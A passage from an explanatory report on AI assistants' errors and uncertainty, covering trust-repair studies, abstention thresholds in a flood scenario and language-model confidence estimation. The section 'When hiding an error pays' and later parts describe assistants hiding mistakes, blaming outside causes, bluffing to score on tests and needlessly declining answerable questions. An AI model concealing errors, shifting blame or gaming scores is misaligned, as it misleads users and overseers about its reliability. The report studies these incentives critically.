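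Other studies also support admitting errors, though they measure different things. Klein, Wurm and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration*, had people build LEGO cars with instructions from a chat assistant. People trusted the assistant more when it reported its mistakes than when it did nothing to repair trust, and early reports tended to work better. Fowler, Gill and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, asked 162 people to compare chatbot apologies. They generally preferred apologies that explained the error, but had no clear preference when the chatbot had made something up.

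TU Dortmund summarises a 2026 experiment with 261 people on restoring trust after a chatbot fails. Explanations and more human-like responses restored stated trust about equally, but significantly more people kept using the chatbot after an explanation.

### Blaming the machine or blaming the data

An explanation also tells people what was at fault. OwnYourAI's *Apologizing artificial intelligence* summarises two experiments from 2026 in which an adviser, an AI or a human expert, gave accurate estimates and then a badly wrong one. Some participants estimated weights and others scored attractiveness. After the error, the adviser said nothing, apologised briefly, apologised and named a limitation of its own, or apologised and blamed an outside cause.

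In Leffrang and colleagues' sandbag experiment, reliance on the AI fell by 0.45 and reliance on the human fell by 0.34, on a scale from 0 to 1. A brief apology from the AI brought no significant recovery. When the task was estimating weights, people returned to the AI's advice more readily if it blamed an outside cause than if it named its own limitation. Neither kind of apology significantly changed their stated confidence in the advice.

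Several earlier studies, however, found advantages in accepting blame. In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, an online study with 37 participants, people thought AI agents that accepted blame were more intelligent and likeable than those that shifted it to others. *Human–Robot Interaction Strategy of Service Robot with Insufficient Capability in Self-Service Shop* cites two more studies in which accepting blame worked better after a failure of competence. But Webb and colleagues cite a navigation experiment in which a robot regained the most trust by blaming outside factors.

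Part of the disagreement may come from people judging different things. Accepting blame is polite, so it may make an agent more likeable without making people more willing to take its next piece of advice. To decide whether to take that advice, they need to know whether the error will happen again. OwnYourAI suggests that people think of an AI's competence as fixed. If so, an admitted weakness gives them a reason to expect more errors, but an unusual outside cause does not.

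The wording of the apologies makes the result harder to interpret. In the internal version, the stated cause was that the AI did not yet support certain features of the image. In the external one, it was that the information people had fed into the AI did not include similar images. Both describe an AI that could not handle an unfamiliar image, and many engineers would call the second a weakness of the AI too. Reliance may have depended more on phrasing than on any real difference in fault.

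Some philosophers doubt that a machine can apologise. *Beyond bullshit* argues that chatbots only echo what people say when they apologise, and are not moral agents whose regret could matter. Even if that is right, an explanation of the error can still help the resident because it may contain facts to act on, while an apology alone gives no indication of whether the next answer will be better.

### Who finds the error

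In the experiments on apologies, people already knew the adviser had been wrong. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) varied who or what corrected the error. Each of 120 participants chatted for about 15 minutes with a friendly chatbot named Drew. After some small talk, Drew made a false statement about health, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, either Drew, an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry or a webpage corrected it.

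All three corrections changed people's beliefs about equally. But people rated Drew's trustworthiness higher when Drew made the correction (5.59 on a seven-point scale) than when Dr. Kerry (4.79) or the webpage (4.76) did. The gap in ratings of Drew's expertise was almost the same. Participants who saw Drew correct the mistake often saw this as a sign of honesty or an ability to learn. One person in the expert group decided that Drew had been "super friendly" to hide a wish to lie.

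Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction avoided any damage to Drew's credibility, but they did not measure trust before the error and had no group in which the error went uncorrected. So their results show that self-correction was better than correction by someone else, but not that it restored trust. Their statistical tests also cover only 102 of the 120 participants. Some of the trust may have been undeserved, since a chatbot that corrects itself in one conversation may repeat the mistake with the next user.

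This is compatible with the news experiment, where the CBC lost more trust by retracting its story than when a third party questioned it. The third party persuaded few people that the story was wrong, whereas all three corrections of Drew's statement were equally persuasive. Once people accept that an error happened, hearing about it from the source seems to help. The CBC's and Drew's corrections also reflected differently on their competence. The CBC admitted that its reporting had fallen short of its standards, while Drew argued against the false claim with evidence, which showed some ability to get the answer right.

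Evidence of ability may matter more than anything the assistant says. Sen and Lee cite robot research in which showing that a system had improved raised trust above its starting level, while verbal repairs failed to do so after repeated failures. This helps reconcile the studies, because people can forgive one mistake if good performance or a convincing correction follows, but the same words become less effective each time the mistake recurs.

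An outside checker can make answers more accurate without increasing trust in the checker or in whoever gave the answers. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned their university courses with a human adviser. In some versions, an AI caught the adviser's mistakes, and everyone ended up with a valid timetable. Participants still trusted the adviser less after a mistake, and they didn't trust the AI significantly more for catching it. If the same holds when a second AI checks an assistant's answers, a developer that shows users every correction may reduce their trust in the assistant and get no credit for the checking.

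### When hiding an error pays

Anyone who cares only about keeping trust therefore has a reason to hide errors. In the news experiment, the CBC lost no trust by staying silent among people who saw no correction, but it lost 0.11 points by issuing the retraction. Even after the third party had raised doubts, the CBC lost less trust by staying silent than by confirming them.

The same pressure can affect an AI without anyone intending it. Developers often train assistants on people's ratings of their replies. If users give lower ratings to replies that admit an earlier mistake, training will make such admissions rarer. Users usually rate a reply right away, before they have had time to discover a hidden error, so the ratings would count against admitting errors but rarely against hiding them. This is a prediction, since none of these experiments trained a system this way.

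In Eiser and White's study, however, people lost far more trust in managers who were found to have hidden a missed danger than in managers who had admitted one. The comparison between Drew and Dr. Kerry also suggests that if an error is bound to come out, the assistant does better to report it first.

But a heavy penalty for hidden errors only deters concealment if people are likely to find them. Suppose that an assistant loses c units of trust if it admits an error, and that if it hides the error, it loses H units if the user finds out and none otherwise. If the chance of discovery is p, hiding loses p·H units on average, which is less than admitting loses whenever p is below c/H. If H is four times c, hiding loses less trust on average whenever the chance of discovery is below 25%. The incentive to hide errors is therefore strongest where users are least able to check the answer, as with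 the tap water.

An assistant tuned to keep people relying on it could also learn to make convenient excuses. OwnYourAI reports that blaming an outside cause for an internal fault might sometimes be permissible, for instance to keep users of a navigation aid calm when the stakes are high. In the flooded city, such an excuse could be dangerous, because if the assistant misread the utility's notice but blamed the utility, the resident would keep trusting the assistant and might ignore the next official warning.

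Developers can weaken these incentives by changing what they reward. Silence was the CBC's best choice for preserving trust, but the retraction was by far the best for the accuracy of readers' beliefs. A developer could score an assistant on whether users end up with true beliefs, including after it corrects an earlier answer. Independent audits that compare old answers with later facts would also make errors more likely to be discovered, and therefore riskier to hide.

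## When is it better to answer, to hedge or to abstain?

Rewarding an assistant for leaving users with true beliefs doesn't settle what it should do when it is unsure what is true. For example, an assistant might think there is an 80% chance that a resident's tap water is safe. Whether it should say the water is safe depends on how a right answer, a wrong answer and no answer would each affect the resident.

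Engineers first worked on this problem for machines that read printed characters, some too worn or smudged to identify. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated each reading as a statistical decision. People assign a weight to every possible consequence in advance, and the best machine has the lowest expected loss. Chow developed the idea further in 1970, and the resulting rule for when to abstain is now called Chow's rule.

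### The answer threshold

Let p be the probability that the assistant's best answer is right. A right answer brings the user a benefit B, a wrong one does harm C, and abstaining is worth A, which can be negative. A plain answer is then worth pB − (1 − p)C on average. It beats abstaining when that exceeds A, which rearranges to

p > (A + C)/(B + C)

The right-hand side is the answer threshold. Suppose B is 1 and C is 3, so an error does three times as much harm as a right answer does good. If the utility's emergency line is working, the assistant can say it doesn't know and refer the resident there. Abstaining then has some value, say A = 0.4, and the threshold is 0.85. If the phones are down and the resident has no other water, abstaining is dangerous, so A might be −1, which lowers the threshold to 0.5. An assistant that is 80% sure should therefore abstain in the first case and answer in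 the second.

For a yes-or-no question, a threshold of 0.5 means always answering, because the likelier answer is at least 50% likely. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, make the same point about the usual version of Chow's rule, which sets no penalty for a right answer, a penalty of 1 for an error and a penalty of c for abstaining. The system should answer when p, the probability that its answer is right, is above 1 − c, so if c is more than 0.5, even a coin toss is better than abstaining. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that when c is 0.2, the system only needs to determine whether p is above 0.8, not whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, give a right answer 1 point, an abstention 0 and an error −λ, which makes the threshold λ/(1 + λ).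 They suggest a λ of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, so the assistant would need to be 50% sure to answer a homework question and 99% sure to give a diagnosis.

No single threshold suits every question. *Removable Defects* (2026) calls the threshold "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant" and describes a system as mis-built if nobody can adjust it when the stakes change.

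So far, both kinds of wrong answer have carried the same penalty. Suppose instead that the penalty is 9 for a miss (calling unsafe water safe) and 1 for a false alarm, with A still at 0.4. The assistant should then call the water safe only if it is more than 94% sure, but it can call the water unsafe if it is more than 70% sure. If silence is dangerous and A is −1, it should never abstain. It should say "safe" if it is more than 83% sure that the water is safe, and "unsafe" otherwise. An assistant that is 80% sure the water is safe would therefore answer "unsafe". It should make clear that this means "treat the water as unsafe", because asserting that the water is contaminated would mislead the resident.

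Weights like these are hard to choose. In *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) note that errors and abstentions may be measured in different units, such as days of illness and minutes on the phone. A developer can instead set the highest acceptable selective risk and answer as many questions as it allows, or fix the coverage and make the risk as low as possible. Franc and colleagues proved that both approaches lead to the same kind of rule as choosing weights does, which is to answer when the expected loss is below some cut-off. Both still involve a value judgement, though a less visible one. If B is 1 and A is 0, requiring 98% certainty amounts to treating an error as 49 times as bad as a right answer is good.

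### When hedging is best

A hedge adds another option if the user responds to it by checking. Let k be the cost of checking, such as the time it takes to reach the utility. If the answer was right, the resident gets B minus that cost. If it was wrong, the check exposes the error and leaves the resident where an abstention would have, again minus the cost. On average, a hedge is worth

pB + (1 − p)A − k

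Hedging is better than abstaining when p is above k/(B − A), and a plain answer is better than hedging when p is above 1 − k/(A + C). With A at 0.4 and k at 0.2, the assistant should abstain when p is below 0.33, hedge from 0.33 to 0.94 and answer plainly above that.

| Chance that the answer is right | Plain answer | Hedge | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −2.20 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 60% | −0.60 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
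| 90% | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| 98% | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.40 |

The hedge helps most at 0.85, the old threshold, where it is worth 0.71 and a plain answer and an abstention are each worth 0.4. Its advantage shrinks as checking becomes harder. In this example it disappears when k reaches 0.51, so at k = 0.6 the hedge is never the best choice. That is a problem in a flood, because failures such as dead phone lines make abstaining dangerous and also make checking harder.

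Some developers already prefer hedges on serious questions. Under the Model Spec, OpenAI's (2025) published rules for its models' behaviour, an assistant should answer medical, legal and financial questions with information and a short disclaimer rather than definitive advice. In one example, a user gets dizzy when standing up. The approved reply gives the typical cause, suggests standing up slowly and lists signs that call for a doctor. A flat diagnosis breaks the rules, as does answering a question about a stock only by explaining why the assistant can't give advice.

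The calculation assumes that people check. If the resident reads "probably safe" and drinks, the hedge is worth no more than a plain answer. If only half of users check, hedging beats abstaining only when p is above 0.78, instead of 0.33. At p = 0.6, it is worth hedging only if more than 86% of users check. In Chung and Yang's drone experiment, the largest group of participants checked a mediocre detector only about half the time. The detector didn't express doubt, so the figure is only a rough guide, but it suggests that developers shouldn't assume users will check.

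Users may also make the opposite mistake and ignore any hedged answer. A hedge is then only as useful as an abstention, and at p = 0.9 a plain answer would have been better for the user. Hedging works only if some users neither accept hedged answers outright nor dismiss them.

### What trust adds to the calculation

An answer also affects whether the resident will listen next time. Let g be the future value that a right answer earns through greater trust, and l the future value that a wrong one loses. If abstaining is worth nothing and has no effect on trust, the threshold becomes

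(C + l)/(B + C + g + l)

The combined threshold always lies between C/(B + C), the threshold without trust, and l/(g + l), the threshold if only trust mattered. Suppose g is 0.5 and l is 1.5, close to the three-to-one ratio in the picture-recognition experiment. The threshold from trust alone is then 0.75, so including trust moves the combined threshold towards 0.75, whether the threshold without trust was higher or lower.

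| Harm of a wrong answer (C) | Threshold without trust | Threshold with trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.875 |

Trust asymmetry therefore justifies more caution about ordinary questions, such as when the school opens, but not about the most serious ones, where the potential harm already requires more certainty than a concern for trust would. More generally, trust raises the threshold only if l/g is greater than C/B.

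The small drop in the last row depends on assuming that g and l are the same for every question. Worse errors probably lose more trust, as severe late mistakes did in Freel and colleagues' image-screening study. If an error with C = 9 lost nine times as much trust as a right answer earned, the threshold would stay at 0.9, and a larger loss would raise it. The calculation supports the conclusion that trust changes the threshold little for grave questions more strongly than it supports answering them more freely.

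Using the same trust penalty for false alarms and misses can also do harm. If a false alarm is scored as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 9, an assistant using the figures in the table would be slower to warn people and slightly quicker to reassure them, the opposite of what people need in a flood. But Eiser and White's participants lost little or no trust in managers who disclosed a false alarm. If a false alarm reduces trust only as much as a correct warning increases it, the threshold for warning stays at 0.5.

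### Does abstaining lose trust?

The trust formula assumes that "I don't know" leaves trust unchanged. If abstaining reduces trust, the assistant should answer more often. For a question with C = 1, a loss of 0.5 per abstention lowers the threshold for answering from 0.625 back to 0.5, which cancels the effect of trust asymmetry.

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how 599 Americans reacted when an AI declined to answer. Each participant read 18 general-knowledge questions with an AI's replies. Depending on the group, the AI declined none, two or four of the questions, and about half of the answers it gave were false. People rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones, but found the false answers more satisfying than no answer. An unexplained "I'm unable to answer that question" scored about 1.2 out of 5 for satisfaction.

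Despite this dissatisfaction, people on average gave the AI much the same overall rating whether or not it had declined questions. The rating covered trustworthiness, competence and usefulness, among other things. However, people who strongly dislike ambiguity rated the systems that abstained 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. These people were also worse at telling true answers from false ones, so Nahar and colleagues advise against lowering standards to please them. Giving a reason raised satisfaction with an abstention from 1.23 to 1.91 when the AI declined two questions, but made no clear difference when it declined four.

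Each abstention therefore seems to reduce trust only slightly on average, at least when an assistant declines no more than about a fifth of questions. However, participants in this study didn't need the answers and couldn't take their questions elsewhere, as real users can. *Learning from AVA* (2026) describes how people reacted to "I don't know" from an assistant for policy and development research. One called it "half of the answer" they were looking for. Another said that after enough such replies, "I'm just going to go and use Google."

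Abstaining can make some people more receptive to later advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight financial decisions with an AI adviser. For about half of them, the AI gave no advice on two of the middle decisions. Everyone received advice on the last two, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the recommended option. The 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest switched in 38% of decisions when the AI had always given advice, and in 53% when it had sometimes abstained. For everyone else, the rates were 73% and 68%, a difference that could be due to chance.

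Wolczynski and colleagues explain the rise by suggesting that confident people tire of weighing advice against their own opinion, and that an occasional abstention spares them some of that effort. But the comparison group had another reason to tire, because their AI recommended an alternative whenever the other group's AI abstained, even to people who had already chosen well. Some of the difference may reflect relief from needless suggestions rather than a liking for abstention.

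### Unequal users, lasting harm and wrong probabilities

People who ask the same question may have very different things to lose. A resident with plenty of bottled water can wait for a better answer, while a parent mixing baby formula faces a larger harm and may have no alternative. Researchers usually assume that the penalty for abstaining is the same in every case, but *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) uses a version of Chow's rule in which the penalty and the threshold for abstaining both vary from case to case.

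A threshold based on the average user can harm those who are most at risk. Suppose an error does a harm of 1 to half of the residents and 9 to the other half, and abstaining has a value of 0. The average harm is 5, which gives a threshold of 0.83. At p = 0.85 the assistant would answer, for an average gain of 0.1 per person, but the safer half would gain 0.7 each and the others would lose 0.5. If the assistant can't find out who is asking, a developer has to decide, without an answer from the formula, whether small gains for some people justify larger risks for others.

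Irreversible harm also needs separate treatment. The resident can't undo a drink of contaminated water, but can usually drink an hour later than planned. If a new notice is certain to settle the matter within the hour, and waiting reduces the value of the answer by only 0.1, abstaining for now is worth 0.9 and the threshold is 0.975. But delay can also be irreversible, since someone who asks whether to leave before the road floods may lose the chance by waiting. If silence would do as much harm as a wrong answer, A equals −C and the threshold is zero, so the assistant should give its best guess however unsure it is.

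These calculations all treat p as the true probability. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. For example, if the threshold is 0.85, an assistant that believes it is 90% likely to be right will answer. If the true figure is 70%, the average result of answering is −0.2, whereas abstaining would have given 0.4.

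### The case for answering less

Many assistants abstain far less often than any plausible weighting of errors and abstentions would justify. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, how many points they would lose for a wrong answer, and allowed them to say "I don't know". The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, even when the penalty for an error was 100 times the reward for a right answer. If a right answer earns one point, a system with 10% errors then averages about −9 points per question, while one that never answers scores zero.

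Market pressure is unlikely to correct this, because people prefer a wrong answer to none even when they rate it as less accurate. Developers who train assistants on users' ratings will therefore tend to reward guessing. The errors also affect people who can't detect them. A popular assistant can give thousands of residents the same wrong answer in one morning, whereas a mistaken neighbour misleads a few.

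An assistant that abstains occasionally can sometimes avoid many errors while giving up very few right answers. Mohamadi and colleagues trained versions of a small model on hard maths problems, with different penalties for errors. The version trained with no penalty got about 89% right and 11% wrong. When the penalty for an error equalled the reward for a right answer, the model still got 88% right but only 6% wrong. This result may not carry over fully to floods, where the assistant lacks information rather than skill.

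### The case for answering more

When an assistant abstains, people still have to decide what to do, and they may turn to a less reliable source. Suppose a resident who hears "I don't know" will believe a neighbour who is right 60% of the time. With B = 1 and C = 3, following the neighbour is worth −0.6, so abstaining is also worth −0.6 and the threshold for answering is 0.6. An assistant that is 75% sure would reduce the chance of harm by answering, even though it would be wrong one time in four. If it had to be 85% sure before answering, it would make fewer errors itself but leave the resident to follow the neighbour's worse advice.

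It is also hard to notice when an assistant withholds a correct answer. If it wrongly says that water is safe, the mistake may end up in the news, but the news is unlikely to cover someone who boiled clean water for a week or went without advice the assistant could have given. Institutions that are blamed for errors but not for failing to answer have a reason to be too cautious.

Greater caution also means losing more right answers. In the maths experiment, a version trained with a penalty of ten cut errors to under 3% but abstained on 34% of the problems. Compared with the version that had a penalty of one, it gave up about seven right answers for each further error it avoided. That is worthwhile only if an error does more than about seven times as much harm as a right answer does good. Wen and colleagues report that training models on examples of abstention can make them decline questions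 they could have answered. Nahar and colleagues cite a test in which Llama-3.1-405B had the lowest rate of false statements when it answered, but wrongly declined 57% of answerable questions.

*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two hypothetical models. The first answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while the second answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first makes far fewer errors, but the second gives almost 15 times as many right answers. If abstaining does neither good nor harm, the first model is better only when an error does more than about 8.4 times as much harm as a right answer does good. The second model might also reach 99% accuracy if it gave only its most confident answers, so Zhang and colleagues recommend setting the threshold for answering outside the model, where developers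 can adjust it without retraining.

Much of the disagreement is about what happens after an assistant says "I don't know". If the user then relies on another source, and the same benefits and harms apply, the assistant should answer only when it is more likely to be right than that source. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained models to choose between solving a problem and passing it to a stronger system. If the stronger system is right 95% of the time and costs nothing extra, the weaker one should answer only when it is more than 95% sure. An assistant should therefore abstain much more readily when the utility is answering calls than when the alternative is a rumour. In both cases, it should probably abstain on the few questions it is most likely to get wrong.

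### Trust or warranted trust?

The trust calculation did not specify who benefits from trust. A developer gains from keeping users whether or not the assistant deserves their trust. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists maintaining the company's "license to operate" among its goals, along with preventing serious harm, though it says that the preamble that states these goals is not a direct instruction to the model. A company can have good reasons to protect its standing, but if it includes its own losses in l, it will choose a threshold that suits itself rather than the resident.

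More trust helps the resident only if it leads to better decisions. Suppose that greater trust makes the resident accept one more answer instead of calling the utility, with B = 1, C = 3 and A = 0.4. On average, accepting the answer is worth 0.2 more than calling if the assistant is right 90% of the time, and 0.2 less if it is right 80% of the time. The break-even point is 85%, the same as the answer threshold. Below it, g is negative for the user, so any increase in trust is harmful, and the user may benefit from an error that makes them stop using the assistant.

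An assistant can also gain trust without becoming more reliable. In the financial experiment, participants with an abstaining AI had read that it would advise when its input was likely to be beneficial, but the researchers chose at random where it would abstain. Its advice was as sound as the advice given to the other group, yet confident participants accepted more of it. The extra acceptance was probably harmless here, but a developer who cared only about trust could get the same effect by making an unreliable assistant look selective. Nahar and colleagues' participants, who were given no such description, did not rate answers as more accurate when they came from a system that sometimes declined.

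Aiming for warranted trust already accounts for the fact that people in an emergency have to believe a source before it can help them, so building trust doesn't need to come first. If an assistant is right 95% of the time about water safety and residents ignore it, they trust it too little, and the developer should try to change that, for example by publishing its record. An assistant may also have good reason to withhold an uncertain guess about the school's opening time if a mistake would make people doubt a reliable flood warning. Both choices should be judged by the quality of people's later decisions.

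Developers should therefore aim for warranted trust. They can do this by counting g and l only where a change in trust would help or harm users, and by leaving lost subscriptions out of the threshold. To know whether a change in trust would help or harm users, they need to measure how often the assistant is right on each kind of question.

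## Can language models tell when they are likely to be wrong?

A rule that an assistant should answer only when it is at least 85% likely to be right is useful only if the assistant can distinguish answers that are 90% likely to be right from those that are 60% likely. This requires a confidence estimate, a number for each answer that tends to be higher when the answer is right. Developers can produce these estimates in several ways, each of which fails on different questions.

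### Where a confidence estimate comes from

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. A confidence estimate that needs no extra computation combines the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, usually by averaging their logarithms. It measures how likely the model was to choose those words, which can differ from how likely they are to be true. For example, a model asked whether some water is drinkable might split nearly all its probability between "safe" and "fine to drink", which lowers the estimate for each answer even though they mean the same thing.

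These probabilities are also often too extreme. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on multiple-choice questions. They had to divide the scores behind its probabilities by 4.1 to bring its confidence into line with its accuracy. With two options, that correction turns 99% confidence into 75%. Corrected confidence differed from accuracy by about five percentage points on average. It was also higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one 90% of the time. This measure is called the AUROC, and a useless signal scores 50%.

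Another method is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy, a popular version, groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups:

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of answers in group k. If all ten answers say the water is safe, H is 0. If eight say safe and two say unsafe, H is 0.50. An even split gives 0.69, the maximum for two groups. Differences in wording no longer affect H, but the assistant has to answer every question several times.

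A developer can also ask the model to rate its own confidence. Kumaran and colleagues had models choose from ten levels between "No chance" and "Almost certain". These ratings separated right from wrong answers less well than the corrected probabilities did. But they helped predict when a model would abstain even after the researchers accounted for those probabilities, so they seem to contain some additional information.

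In self-verification, the model reads its own answer and judges whether it is true, and the probability it gives to the word "True" serves as the confidence estimate. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compared this method with averaging token probabilities in five small models. On hard school science questions, self-verification raised the AUROC of one model, Qwen-7B, from 0.56 to 0.89. On questions designed to catch common misconceptions, it raised Qwen-7B's AUROC only from 0.59 to 0.67 and lowered the smallest model's from 0.56 to 0.36, which is worse than guessing. Adding up the log-probabilities instead of averaging them was often the better choice on these questions. A model that gives a myth as its answer will probably also judge the myth to be true when it checks, though Phalod does not claim that this explains the difference.

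Finally, developers can train a separate selector on answers they have already marked right or wrong. Some selectors are language models that read the question and the answer. Others, called probes, are small programs that read the answering model's internal activity. A selector can learn which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong, but only among the kinds in its training data.

Errors that the model makes consistently are hard to detect with any of these signals. Terven and colleagues point out that methods based on agreement can miss such errors. In the flooded city, every repeated answer would draw on the same seven o'clock notice, so the assistant could say ten times out of ten that the water was safe. Its confidence would reflect how clearly the notice was written, without accounting for the notice being two hours old.

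### The risk-coverage curve

To compare confidence signals, researchers sort a model's answers from most to least confident and calculate the selective risk at each level of coverage. Suppose the assistant has answered five questions about the flood and got three right. Signal A puts the answers in the order right, right, wrong, right, wrong, while signal B puts them in the order wrong, right, wrong, right, right.

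| Coverage | Selective risk with signal A | Selective risk with signal B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 100% |
| 40% | 0% | 50% |
| 60% | 33% | 67% |
| 80% | 25% | 50% |
| 100% | 40% | 40% |

The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage. The area under it, or AURC, summarises the curve in one number, and lower is better. Averaging the risk across the rows gives a rough AURC of 0.20 for signal A and 0.61 for signal B. A signal that ranked answers at random would average 0.40. Even a perfect signal would score 0.13 here, because the two wrong answers have to be included as coverage approaches 100%.

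A low area under the curve doesn't guarantee that a confidence threshold will work. The curve depends only on the order of the answers, so a signal could rank them perfectly while giving all of them more than 99% confidence. An assistant with an 85% threshold would then answer every question. A threshold needs a signal that is calibrated as well as good at ranking answers, and a signal can have either property without the other.

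### Why models learn to guess

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this scoring teaches models to bluff, as it does with students. Even guessing a stranger's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores better on average than answering "I don't know". A model that guesses when it is unsure will therefore score higher on nearly every leaderboard than an otherwise identical model that always admits it is unsure. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

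Kalai and colleagues attribute errors partly to guessing and partly to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. They prove that this stage produces errors even if the text contains none. Writing only true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones, and nobody can do that for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model can be expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

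Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in those cases, but not while the main tests penalise that answer. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the tests that developers already compete on to penalise errors more than abstentions. They doubt that adding a few specialised tests for made-up answers would outweigh the others.

### What happens when a model may abstain

Some older models abstained readily when told they could. Kumaran and colleagues asked GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions, each with four possible answers. It got 63.7% right when it had to choose one. When it could also abstain, it declined to answer 56.6% of the questions, but got only 69.1% of the rest right.

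GPT-4o gave up about 34 right answers per 100 questions to avoid 23 wrong ones, which was a poor trade-off. Yet its corrected confidence was good at ranking right answers above wrong ones, so its decisions evidently didn't make full use of the information it had. If confidence in right and wrong answers followed two bell curves of equal width, an outside filter could have used that confidence to select the same number of answers, with about 94% of them right. That estimate is rough, but the gap between it and GPT-4o's actual performance is too large for the assumption to explain.

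GPT-4o did use its confidence to decide whether to answer, but only loosely. At about 77% confidence, it was as likely to abstain as to answer, and each ten-point rise in confidence lowered its chance of abstaining by about 12 points. The instructions probably made it too cautious. They warned that some questions might have no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry", although every question had a right answer.

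The researchers also showed that low confidence causes abstention. They altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, to resemble the activity that accompanies high or low confidence. Abstention fell from 66.5% at the strongest low-confidence setting to 7.0% at the strongest high-confidence one. Accuracy on the questions the model answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%, so here too it had been withholding many correct answers.

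### Training with a penalty for errors

Mohamadi and colleagues trained models on maths problems with different penalties for errors. They also ran a more controlled experiment with logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. In this experiment, they trained a small model separately with each of six values of λ, the number of points lost for an error.

| Penalty for an error (λ) | Wrong answers | Abstentions |
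|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 15% | Almost none |
| 1, 2 or 5 | Under 2% | 5–10% of easy puzzles, 60–95% of hard ones |
| 10 | Under 1% | About 10% of easy puzzles, over 95% of hard ones |
| 20 | None | All puzzles |

In the middle rows, the model learned to abstain mainly where it was weak, which is encouraging. In the last row, with λ at 20, it should have answered whenever it was more than 95% sure, but it stopped answering altogether. The version with a penalty of 10 nearly did the same, abstaining on 97% of the easy puzzles early in training before it gradually started answering them again. A model that abstains on everything gets no practice at answering, so a heavy penalty may leave it stuck abstaining before it becomes accurate enough to risk an answer.

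No version was best at every penalty. The model that always answered averaged 0.84 points per puzzle when errors carried no penalty, but −2.36 when the penalty was 20 points per error. At that higher penalty, the version trained with a penalty of 10 averaged 0.56. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model that was given the current penalty in its instructions, but it became only slightly more cautious as the penalty rose. An assistant that handles questions about both homework and drinking water would therefore need several trained versions, or a threshold set outside the model.

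Abstentions can also be useful to other software. When the most cautious version declined a puzzle, the researchers passed it to a slightly less cautious one, and so on. This solved 88% of the puzzles, with an average of 2.2 attempts per puzzle.

### Trained abstention or an outside filter?

Two comparisons from October 2026 suggest that training a model to abstain has little advantage over filtering its answers afterwards. Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, with each approach answering the same share of questions. When models trained with TruthRL, a leading form of abstention training, withheld an answer, the original model would have been wrong 84% of the time. The figure was 85% for a filter based on semantic entropy, applied to the untrained model, and 59% for one based on plain token probabilities. TruthRL still made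 fewer errors overall, but this was because the training had improved its answers.

They then trained the models only to answer correctly and used a probe to decide which answers to withhold. Averaged over 27 comparisons, about 26% of the answers given were wrong, compared with 27.5% for TruthRL. The gain was small, but the filter also left coverage, the share of questions answered, adjustable. Retraining TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, which should have moved its threshold from 25% to 75%, changed its coverage by less than five points in eight of nine settings. Penalties had a much larger effect in Mohamadi and colleagues' work, so the effect of a reward seems to depend heavily on the task and the training method.

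In Zhang and colleagues' approach, training for accuracy often weakened the model's own confidence signals. The probe still worked because they refitted it after the training. Developers who update an assistant should therefore assume that its old thresholds no longer apply.

Terven and colleagues tested ways to decide when Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, should answer a question. For a filter that needed little computing, they asked the model whether its answer was true and corrected the resulting probability using 500 questions with known answers. With this filter, the model answered 20.2% of the trivia questions in TriviaQA and got 23.0% of those wrong. With a separately trained selector, it answered 30.9% and got only 14.5% of those wrong. Twelve attempts to train the model itself to abstain gave inconsistent results and took 24 hours of computing, compared with two for the selector.

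The selector was then tested on NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions, without further adjustment. It released an answer only if its estimate of the probability that the answer was right exceeded the threshold.

| Questions | Threshold | Share answered | Share of answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 65% | 41% | 84% |
| TriviaQA | 85% | 21% | 89% |
| NQ-Open | 65% | 15% | 54% |
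| NQ-Open | 85% | 4% | 66% |

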